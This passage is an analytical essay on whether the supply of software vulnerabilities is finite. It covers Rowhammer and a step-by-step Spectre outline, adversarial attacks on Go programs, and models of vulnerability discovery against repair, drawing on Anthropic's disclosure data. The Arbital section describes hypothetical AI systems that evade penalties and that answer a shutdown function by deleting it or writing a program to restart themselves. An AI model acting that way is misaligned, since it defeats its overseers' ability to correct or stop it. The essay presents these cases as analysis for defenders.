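Computing has its own equivalents of lithium-7. Programmers use a simplified model of a computer in which memory keeps whatever a program last wrote there and work the processor cancels leaves no trace. Real machines violate both assumptions, and attackers can exploit the difference.

Rowhammer lets a program change memory that it has no permission to write to. A memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. Reading one row slightly disturbs the rows next to it, which normally doesn't matter because the chip restores every charge many times a second. But if a program reads the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.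 The next year two researchers at Google used the effect to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary program.

Spectre, which researchers published in January 2018, breaks the rule about cancelled work. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and carries on before it knows whether the guess is right. Suppose a program correctly checks that a requested position lies inside a table before it reads from the table. The attack then goes like this:

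1. The attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor comes to guess that the check will pass.
2. The attacker asks for a position far outside the table, where a secret is stored.
3. The processor guesses wrongly and reads the secret, say the number 83. It then uses the number to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next.
4. The processor finishes the check, finds the mistake and cancels both reads. But the contents of place 83 are now in its cache, a small store of recently used data.
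5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. Number 83 comes back fastest, which reveals the secret.

The victim's program contains no mistake in the ordinary sense, so even a perfect reader of its source code could approve it. Mozilla's finding that AI had turned up no Firefox bug that an elite human couldn't have found is therefore weak evidence about flaws like these. Cryptography may have similar flaws, since a new mathematical method can break a scheme that programmers have implemented without error.

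Defenders could have listed Rowhammer as a possible kind of vulnerability before it existed. Memory engineers had known for decades that cells could disturb their neighbours, but treated this as a reliability problem. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel at Princeton heated a computer's memory with a lamp and used the resulting bit flips to break out of Java's protections. No one had publicly connected the two findings and asked whether software alone could flip the bits. Even so, a complete list of vulnerabilities in 2003 might have been right to leave Rowhammer out, because the oldest module in which Kim and colleagues found errors dated from 2010, by which time manufacturers had packed the cells much closer together.

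Spectre is the better example of a flaw that was there all along. Mass-market processors had been executing instructions ahead of time, based on guesses, since the mid-1990s, and by 2005 researchers had published attacks that used the timing of the cache. Both facts were public for more than a decade before anyone combined them. Several researchers then did so independently at about the same time, which suggests that the flaw was not especially hard to find once people looked in the right place. A defender who listed a processor's assumptions as well as its parts could have written down "cancelled work leaves no trace" and tested it. But listing them all is difficult because a physical machine has a great many, including ones about its heat, power use and sound.

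Both cases show that new kinds of vulnerability turn up in systems that experts have studied for years. They are weaker evidence that greater capability will keep revealing more, because researchers of ordinary human ability found both.

Defenders have also struggled to close either kind once they knew of it. Memory manufacturers added circuits that refresh the neighbours of a heavily used row. In 2020 researchers bypassed these circuits on 13 of 42 modules by hammering many rows at once, and in 2021 others did so on all 40 modules they tested by using irregular access patterns. One common repair for Spectre replaced a dangerous type of jump with a return instruction, but in 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich showed that attackers could exploit the return instruction too on some processors.

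### The nearest route not yet blocked

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave a general explanation of why repairs fail like this. His *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI system that searches for the best way to reach a badly specified goal. Suppose the goal is human happiness and the system plans to give people heroin. If its programmers penalise that, the system moves to the next-best option, which is probably something similar, such as cocaine. If they penalise all known drugs, the next option is to research a new one, and if they penalise that too, it may be to pay humans to hand out the heroin. Each penalty works as worded, but it doesn't change what made the first option score well, so other options with the same property still score well.

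A companion entry, Arbital's *Patch resistance*, uses "patch-resistant" for problems in which most simple fixes make the difficulty reappear elsewhere. Such problems may still be solvable. In one example, programmers give an AI system a shutdown function, and the system deletes it because it can achieve more while running. When they penalise the deletion, the system writes a program that restarts it after each shutdown.

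The argument also applies to security if an attacker takes the place of the AI system and repairs take the place of penalties. Someone who wants to control a server will use any flaw that makes it possible. If defenders close one, the attacker looks for another, and the easiest place to look is often right beside the repair.

Arbital gives three preconditions. The agent must choose its actions by their results, so that when one route is blocked, it looks for another with the same result. The possible routes must be too varied for anyone to describe all those similar to the blocked one. The people writing the patches must lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because designers who forbid the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none works almost like the centre. Real computer systems allow far more varied routes, but some parts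 are small enough to check completely.

For defenders, the argument also assumes that the next route takes an attacker little more work than the one they closed. If an attacker has three routes that take 10, 11 and 12 hours of work, closing the first two gains the defender two hours. If they take 10, 11 and 5,000 hours, closing the first two stops almost every attacker. The argument gives a reason to expect that another route exists, but not that it will take little work.

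The comments on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an essay on whether an AI system could learn general restrictions from examples of patches, describe a real case. In 1981 Eurisko, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed a fleet that won a national naval wargame tournament. The organisers changed the next year's rules to reward agile fleets. Eurisko, with Lenat's guidance, won again, partly by sinking its own damaged ships to keep the rest of the fleet agile. The organisers then threatened to end the tournament if Lenat entered a third time, in effect giving up on closing the loopholes and limiting the agent instead.

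In a comment on the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts the basic reasoning but draws a narrower conclusion. Christiano thinks sensible designers would never build a system that maximises something flawed and then rule out the bad results one by one. On that reading, the argument counts against only that design method. Arbital similarly advises allowing only approved strategies, instead of everything except a list of banned ones.

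### Patching Go programs

The board game Go is a cleaner test than software because researchers can repeatedly train an attacker and repair the defender. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure search in visits per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at about 64.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, a research team's website, documents attacks by programs trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. One early attack exploited the rule that lets a player pass, so the team added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its own territory. They then trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. This cyclic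 attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, even though the attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

The cyclic attack has been much harder to stop than the passing trick. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

For the first defence, KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions with cyclic groups. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which used 8% as much computing as the defence, that attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. A separate attacker found a new exploit, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

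The next defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier attackers but not new ones. For the last defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design that might have avoided the blind spot, but it had the same one.

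| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | The same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
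| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, and the other figures come from the paper. The May 2024 version was trained on positions from both attacks on its predecessor, but it still lost more than half its games to the next attacker at the highest level of search.

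The defences had some success. An attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help it. Defending against any fixed attack also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might one day make a Go program fully robust, if researchers find a way to produce varied attacks with less computing.

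Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the cyclic one. This supports the nearest-unblocked argument much better than the idea that new kinds of attack keep appearing, for which the gift attack is the only good example. Humans found the variations about equally easy to handle, because a person who understands the trick can apply that understanding to a ring of any size. A player that learned the concept could therefore close off all the variations, but none of the three defences taught the concept.

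Wu gives a reason for this in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but there are "just too many corner cases". Groups differ in how many free points surround them, how large their internal spaces are, whether they share free points with an enemy group, and so on. Twenty such features with only two values each would make about a million combinations. The program learns the ones it practises on but can still fail on some of the rest.

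Later research has reduced the problem but not solved it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two types of network and cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 of the old cyclic attacker's games, and Tseng and colleagues had found that old attacks are easier to defend against than new ones. The same weakness appears in other games. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker trained against frozen *Street Fighter* players learned to win more than half the time against players from every training method compared.

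The Go example may overstate the difficulty for ordinary software, because a programmer can delete faulty code, whereas extra practice games only nudge a neural network towards better judgements. But *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports a similar outcome for AI agents working on real software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defending agent changed the source code. In one, a test confirmed that the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the repair and got round it. The rounds came from continuing contests, so they are not independent trials. They also don't show whether the code had an endless supply of flaws or the defending agent wrote narrow repairs. Either way, stopping the known exploit was weak evidence that the vulnerability was closed.

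### If the stock grows with the search

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model holds the number of vulnerabilities, N, fixed, and enough search by both sides leaves the attacker with no usable vulnerabilities. A simple extension, which is not in their paper, lets N grow. Suppose each side spends search effort x, and searchers at that level can recognise N = kx vulnerabilities, where k > 1. Each further unit of effort then finds one vulnerability and makes k more recognisable.

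The attacker finds x of them. The defender also finds x out of kx, and so misses a share of 1 − 1/k. If the two sides search independently, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is:

E[S] = x(1 − 1/k)

This rises in proportion to x and has no limit. The table compares it with a fixed stock of 100.

| Effort on each side | N fixed at 100 | N = 1.1x | N = 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 5 |
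| 50 | 25 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 91 | 500 |

Suppose there are initially 100 vulnerabilities within reach and each unit of effort adds k more, so that after x units there are N = 100 + kx. The outcome is very different when k is just above 1 than when it is just below. If k is 0.5, both sides have found every vulnerability after 200 units of effort. If k is 0.9, this takes 1,000 units. If k is exactly 1, they never finish, and the number of zero-days the attacker has rises towards 100. If k is above 1, that number grows without limit.

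New vulnerabilities therefore have to keep appearing at least as fast as searchers find the old ones. If N grew only with the square root of effort, as 100√x, both sides would have found everything by an effort of 10,000. Spectre and the gift attack show that N can grow, but no one has measured k, and a few examples can't show that it is above 1. Chauvin predicts that no later model will find as many latent vulnerabilities as Claude Mythos Preview did, which amounts to a bet that N grows slowly for the code Mythos reviewed.

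The assumption of equal effort also favours the attacker. If the attacker's capability determines which flaws the attacker can recognise, a defender finds all of those flaws by putting in k times as much effort, which is only 10% more when k is 1.1. The defender loses this advantage if the extra search also helps the attacker, for example because defenders publish their methods or companies release the same models to everyone.

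### Knowing when a search is complete

People sometimes appeal to mathematics to argue that the search for vulnerabilities can never end. They usually cite a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

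No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever reveals a certain password. If such a checker existed, it could also be used to tell whether any program P eventually finishes. A new program could run P with its output hidden and then reveal the password, so it would reveal the password exactly when P finishes. Checking the new program would therefore show whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

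The theorem rules out a universal vulnerability detector that never makes a mistake and always gives an answer. It leaves a lot possible:

- Someone can prove that a particular program has a particular property.
- A checker can answer either "safe" or "don't know", and developers can rewrite whatever it doesn't approve.
- Developers can use restricted languages in which every program is easy to check.

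Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could check them all, but the number of possible states for a single kilobyte of memory has more than 2,400 digits. The theorem does not imply that any given program has a flaw, or that new flaws will keep appearing, so it gives much less support to the idea of an endless list of vulnerabilities than it first seems to.

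Defenders can't easily tell whether they have finished. In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that when a search stops finding flaws, this does not generally show that the flaws are gone. He borrows a comparison from Halvar Flake (Thomas Dullien), who co-developed the 2015 Rowhammer exploit and likens looking for bugs to fishing in a murky lake. If the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or you may need a net instead of a rod. For most of the time that Spectre existed, defenders were using methods that could not find it, and they had no way of knowing this.

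A proof can do better than a search, but only for the properties it covers and only if its assumptions hold. In Saxe's example, someone proves that a program cannot leak secrets as long as the data it processes is safe. The program then downloads its data from a trusted website that an attacker has taken over. The proof is still valid, but it no longer rules out a leak because the data may not be safe.

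Saxe still wants defenders to fix as many bugs as they can, and thinks they could now make it quite expensive for attackers to find the remaining ones first, especially in the most widely used code. Saxe expects bugs that depend on knowledge from outside the program to last longest. For example, a hospital might allow only doctors who are US citizens to see certain patient records, while its software also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If the rule isn't written down where the searcher can read it, even a superintelligent searcher cannot tell that the program is wrong. And if the hospital later changes the rule, software that was correct can become vulnerable without any change to the code.

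## The view that repair, not discovery, decides the race

Whether the number of vulnerabilities is finite matters less if defenders can't fix the ones they already know about. Some researchers think defenders have reached that point, and that better search now mostly adds to the repair backlog. Even if the number is finite, the backlog will grow as long as defenders find vulnerabilities faster than they fix them.

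### Two pools and a bottleneck

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the flaws that defenders have found separately from those they haven't. The latent stock, U, changes at the rate

dU/dt = η − d − χ

where η is the introduction rate, d is the rate of discovery, and χ is removal by other means, as when developers delete old code without noticing the flaw in it. Discoveries that need action enter the backlog, B:

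dB/dt = a − r

Here a is the rate at which those discoveries arrive, and r is the repair rate, which cannot exceed μ, the capacity of the people and tools that do the repairs. Discovery is proportional to the stock, so defenders find fewer flaws as fewer remain. If the long-run average of a exceeds μ, the backlog grows without limit.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 latent flaws and no backlog. It gains 50 new flaws a month and can repair 60. Every discovery needs a repair, χ is zero, and search and repair run continuously.

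| | Search finds 10% of the stock a month | Search finds 50% of the stock a month |
|---|---|---|
| Latent stock settles at | 500 | 100 |
| Backlog peaks at | 239, after 16 months | 804, after about 8 months |
| Backlog clears after | about 50 months | about 90 months |
| All open flaws after one year | 880 | 880 |

The stock settles at 500 flaws if searchers find 10% of them a month and at 100 if they find 50%, because in both cases they find 50 a month, as many as developers add. But searching five times as hard leaves exactly as many open flaws after a year. While there is a backlog, repairers close 60 flaws a month and developers add 50, so the total falls by ten a month however hard anyone searches. The extra search makes a difference only after about 50 months, when the slower searchers run out of known flaws and their total stays at 500. With the faster search, the total keeps falling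 and reaches 100 after seven and a half years.

Extra repair capacity helps much sooner. Doubling their capacity to 120 flaws a month would let the faster searchers clear their backlog in about 13 months instead of 90, because repairs would exceed new flaws by 70 a month instead of 10. If they could repair only 45 a month, the total would grow by five a month no matter how much they searched.

Treating known and unknown flaws alike slightly understates the value of search. Defenders with a list of 800 flaws can repair the worst ones first, which they can't do with flaws that nobody has found. Faghani expects overload to erode this advantage, because people with too many reports to assess will rank them badly. In the model, L is the rate at which findings arrive divided by the rate at which staff can assess them. When L is above 1, the quality of their ranking falls to 1/(1 + γ(L − 1)), where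 γ is their sensitivity to overload. With γ at 1, twice as many findings as they can handle would halve the quality. Faghani assumed this formula rather than deriving it from measurements.

Exposure also depends on how fast attackers work. An organisation is exposed to a flaw for the time it takes to repair it, minus the time attackers need to build a reliable exploit. If repair takes 43 days and an exploit takes 30, the organisation is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the exploit time to 10 days, exposure rises to 33 days, even though repair is no slower.

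Faghani also simulated a network of 260 systems in which an attacker can spread from one system to others that trust it. In the simulation, AI made discovery eight times as fast, and a few hubs linked much of the network. One intervention doubled repair capacity, and another, segmentation, weakened the links between systems by 60%. A company might segment its network by stopping one department's computers from reaching another's.

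| Intervention | Backlog per system | Compromised share, weighted by importance | Size of the cascade | Time steps until 20% is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair capacity | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 2.4 |

Faghani writes in the abstract that segmentation can reduce the spread more than faster repair in networks with hubs. These results come from such a network, but repair did better than segmentation on every measure, and adding segmentation to repair helped only a little. I wouldn't put much weight on either conclusion, because the data are synthetic and there is no basis for assuming that doubling repair capacity and cutting 60% of the links have similar costs. Even with both interventions, the attacker ended up with over 60% of the network by importance.

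### When attackers multiply

A backlog does harm only when someone attacks it, so *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, the queueing model from October 2026, tracks how many times attackers exploit each flaw before defenders patch it. In the main version, each active attacker draws in others at rate λ, and uses the exploit and then leaves at rate θ. The number of attackers on an open flaw therefore tends to grow at rate λ − θ.

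Defenders discover each flaw at a rate δ and can repair flaws at a rate μ. New flaws, arriving at a rate γ, use up part of that capacity, so only the remainder, μ − γ, is spare. The expected number of exploits is finite only if both of these hold:

δ > λ − θ

μ − γ > λ − θ

The numerical example starts with a system that meets both conditions and then doubles the capabilities of both sides.

| | At the start | After both sides double |
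|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth, λ − θ | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Discovery, δ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair capacity, μ − γ | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

This result counts against the view that repair is always the bottleneck. Repair was the slower of the two defences at the start, but after the doubling, discovery fails to keep up with the attackers. Spare repair capacity grew sixfold because the example holds the introduction rate at 0.8. If AI also doubled the introduction rate, to 1.6, spare capacity would be only 0.4 and defenders would fall short on both conditions.

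The paper also finds that the best way to divide a fixed budget between discovery and repair is to make the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity. With a budget of 0.7 and new flaws arriving at a rate of 0.3, repair gets 0.5 and discovery gets 0.2. Repair gets more because it must deal with the new flaws before it can reduce the queue. This assumes that a unit of discovery costs the same as a unit of repair, which is unlikely now that AI has made discovery cheap.

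The unbounded result also depends on attackers multiplying indefinitely. In another version of the model, attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, and the expected number of exploits stays finite. That number can still be large, so the practical advice is much the same.

### From a report to a released fix

Anthropic keeps an unusually detailed public record of what happens to flaws after AI finds them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of released fixes for 629. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the same record as of May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

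| | Reported | Fix released | Share | Reported, no known fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Although the share of reports with a fix doubled, the number without one tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, while about three fixes a day were released.

Critics often quote a lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts it at 217, only 15 more than in early September, and compares that increase with 11,813 new findings over the same two months. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains the difference between 217 and 629. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they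 replied. The larger number is the better measure of repair. Comparing fixes with findings is also misleading, because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the findings.

The 4,458 figure probably overstates the real backlog. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, often at maintainers' request, and warns that some may be false positives. Of 34 published reports to curl that VulnCheck examined, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet assessed nine. Other flaws already had fixes. VulnCheck's June review of the ledger includes one in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it.

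Much of the delay comes before anyone starts on a repair. Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), and had reviewed only about a fifth of its candidates by hand. Sending unreviewed reports shifts this work to maintainers, who are often volunteers. According to a passage reposted by longform.social, some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

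There are signs of the poor ranking that Faghani's model predicts. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When nearly all reports are marked urgent, maintainers have to rank them again. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which saves its maintainers some work but lets attackers read the reports.

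### From a released fix to closure

Once a fix is out, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. Verizon's 2026 data breach report measured how well organisations do this for flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which ought to be their highest priority. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and the median repair time rose from 32 days to 43 (Information Security Buzz). They partly fixed another 58% and did nothing about the remaining 16% (Blizine, 2026).

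Verizon also found that the number of these flaws had risen by 50%. So for every 100 flaws in 2024, organisations fully fixed 38, and for the corresponding 150 in 2025, they fixed 39. They seem to have fixed about as many flaws as before while more arrived, which is what Faghani's model would predict if repair capacity were fixed. AI search can't have caused much of this, since Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says the incidents occurred between November 2024 and October 2025, before Project Glasswing began.

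*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a worse figure, a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws. The gap between 43 and 87 days may reflect different organisations or different definitions of a completed repair, so it doesn't show that patching slowed down again in 2026.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that averages hide the organisations most at risk. They describe "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install patches. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone think this neglect may even have been reasonable, because there have always been more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, and an unremarkable company could expect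 to be left alone. AI makes that expectation less safe by making each additional attack cheaper.

Attackers also keep looking for devices that never receive a patch. In the first week of September 2026, decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit a 2017 flaw in the testing tool PHPUnit and a 2018 flaw in Fortinet's network equipment, according to data on the public tracker Zero Day Clock. An attempt doesn't prove a vulnerable machine was there, but attackers would have little reason to keep trying if they never found one.

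Releasing a fix can make unpatched devices less safe. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't updated. If a tenth of devices never update, writing patches twice as fast doesn't protect that tenth and gives attackers the information sooner.

### How soon attackers strike, and how often

Estimates of the time between publication and exploitation vary widely. In CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), attackers used 36% of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar findings from the security company Rapid7. But *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's median as 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from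 120 in 2025. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) finds a median of 272 days for 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue, with 47% taking more than a year.

The way each group counts explains some of this. Heaton measures the time until CISA lists a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. CISA started its catalogue only in November 2021, so any flaw published before November 2020 automatically took more than a year to be listed. CrowdSec times attacks on working servers and covers only flaws it tracked from late 2024 onwards. Its figures are probably a better guide to how fast attackers move now, while Heaton's show that old flaws stay useful to them.

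For defenders, the early attacks matter more than the median. If half of organisations need more than 43 days to repair a flaw and attackers use 85% of CrowdSec's exploited flaws within a month, most of these attacks begin before many organisations have repaired the flaw. Some begin before defenders could have done anything. In VulnCheck's data, 23% of exploited flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025.

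AI may shorten the interval further. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* cites a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop and run exploits. They took control of their first real target in under four hours and went on to compromise at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

However, attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. For flaws found with the help of AI, the share was 1.3% (14 of 1,061). In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of flaws known to be exploited grew by only 10%.

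The falling share of published flaws known to be exploited is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Zero Day Clock does not calculate this share, because the number of published flaws has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organisations register them. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity also points out that evidence of exploitation often emerges long after a flaw is published, and that the main AI search campaigns had been running for only part of the period.

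If the 1.4% held for the 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix, attackers would eventually use about 62 of them. Maintainers could probably repair 62 flaws quickly if they knew which ones. This is the best argument for putting effort into ranking the backlog instead of trying to clear it. The share could rise, however, if Murphy and Stone are right that a shortage of skilled labour has held attackers back.

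### The PHP flaws

The emergency repairs to PHP in October 2026, described earlier, show how hard it is to pick out the few dangerous flaws in a backlog. When a review by AI companies raised the alarm in August 2026, one of the two flaws had been in the backlog since 2024, so discovery was not the bottleneck. More repair capacity might have helped, since few engineers understood that part of the code. But the maintainers moved much faster once further investigation showed them how serious the flaw was. Better AI search therefore sped up this repair by showing which item in the backlog deserved attention.

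The case also shows a risk of short disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic argues that other searchers are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it quiet for three months no longer protects anyone. But PHP's maintainers took more than 30 days after the August alarm to release a repair. Under a strict 30-day deadline, attackers could have read about the flaws before anyone could install it.

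### New flaws from AI-written code

Faster repair reduces the total number of vulnerabilities only if it outpaces the introduction of new ones, and AI now affects that rate too. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave GitHub Copilot, one of the first AI coding assistants, 89 programming scenarios in which a well-known security mistake was likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote contained a vulnerability. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models a set of 80 coding tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution, and 45% of the results were insecure.

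Both tests used tasks that make mistakes likely, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary code. Neither test measured how often human programmers would have made the same mistakes. Models have also improved a great deal since, so the figures are a poor guide to code written in late 2026.

The amount of code matters as much as its quality. Suppose AI halves the number of flaws per line, but developers release three times as much code. The organisation in Faghani's example would then gain 75 flaws a month instead of 50. With capacity for 60 repairs, its backlog of unrepaired flaws would grow by 15 a month.

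New technology adds flaws of its own. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reports that the company Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. The protocol has existed only since November 2024. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of those it reported privately still had no fix. VulnCheck already lists 28 vulnerabilities in AI products that attackers are known to have exploited.

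### The reply: fixes that arrive with the finding

The worst figures are for flaws that outsiders report to volunteers. A company that searches its own code doesn't have to persuade anyone that a flaw is real, and it can announce the flaw and the fix together. According to The Next Web, Google's own staff reported most of the vulnerabilities fixed in a recent Chrome update. Garrity harshly criticizes Anthropic's ledger but concludes from the exploitation data that AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen their software than to help attackers find flaws first.

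KIberblick points out that Anthropic's count leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a large number of repairs inside Anthropic itself. The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret, because an "issue" may be far less serious than a vulnerability in a widely used library and there is no figure for how many remain. Still, the 12% fix rate describes only one part of the campaign.

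Careful checking seems to raise the fix rate for outsiders' reports too. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search, has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects and says that 80% now have a fix. It credits its practice of checking every finding and preparing a reproducible demonstration before contacting the maintainer. That takes time for each flaw, so the approach may not scale to thousands.

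AI can also write patches. Anthropic includes a patch or a workaround with its reports where possible, and cites this as one reason for the shorter deadlines. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average. By contrast, *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) notes that a serious flaw from the first weeks of Project Glasswing typically took about two weeks to patch, and that only 75 of the first 530 had a patch at the time. The planted flaws may have been easier to patch, but much of the difference probably comes from the work people do once a patch is written, such as reviewing it and checking that other software still runs.

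Montenegro doubts that better models will remove that work. An exploit either succeeds or fails, so an AI system can try thousands of times and learn from the results without human help. A repair is not as easy to test. Running the original exploit against the new code shows whether that exploit still works, but a slightly different one might succeed. The contests between AI agents described earlier support this, since the attacker nearly always won even after the defending agent had changed the code. Montenegro accepts that defenders can easily verify that they have installed a patch or blocked a particular route, and expects them to rely more on such measures.

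Speed also helps defenders less once an attacker is inside. Majumdar and Chavan model a defender who can invest in discovery before an attack, repair after one, or both. In their numerical experiments, faster repair after a compromise shortened the compromise but did not make one less likely. To prevent a compromise, the defender has to find and close the flaw before an attacker exploits it.

AI is therefore likely to speed up writing patches more than installing them. An AI system might write a patch for a power station's controller within an hour, but the operator might still have to wait months for a shutdown to install it. Under its new policy, Anthropic allows for this by negotiating separate timelines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a shared technical standard.

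## The view that whole kinds of vulnerability should be removed without listing them

If defenders can't repair flaws as fast as searchers find them, they can try to reduce the number of repairs needed. Developers can use tools that make a kind of flaw impossible, or design a system so that any single flaw gives an attacker very little. Neither approach requires a list of individual flaws.

The potential gain is large. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors usually make up 70% of vulnerabilities in the software industry. The organisation in Faghani's example gained 50 flaws a month and could repair 60, so its total fell by ten a month. If 70% of its new flaws were memory errors and its developers stopped making them, it would gain only 15 a month and its total would fall by 45. To achieve that through repair alone, it would have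 to repair 95 a month.

### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, the languages most operating systems and browsers are mostly written in, programmers have to manage memory themselves. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 16 characters and an attacker sends 20. Unless the program checks the length, the last four characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that is the address of the next instruction to run, the attacker can take control of the program.

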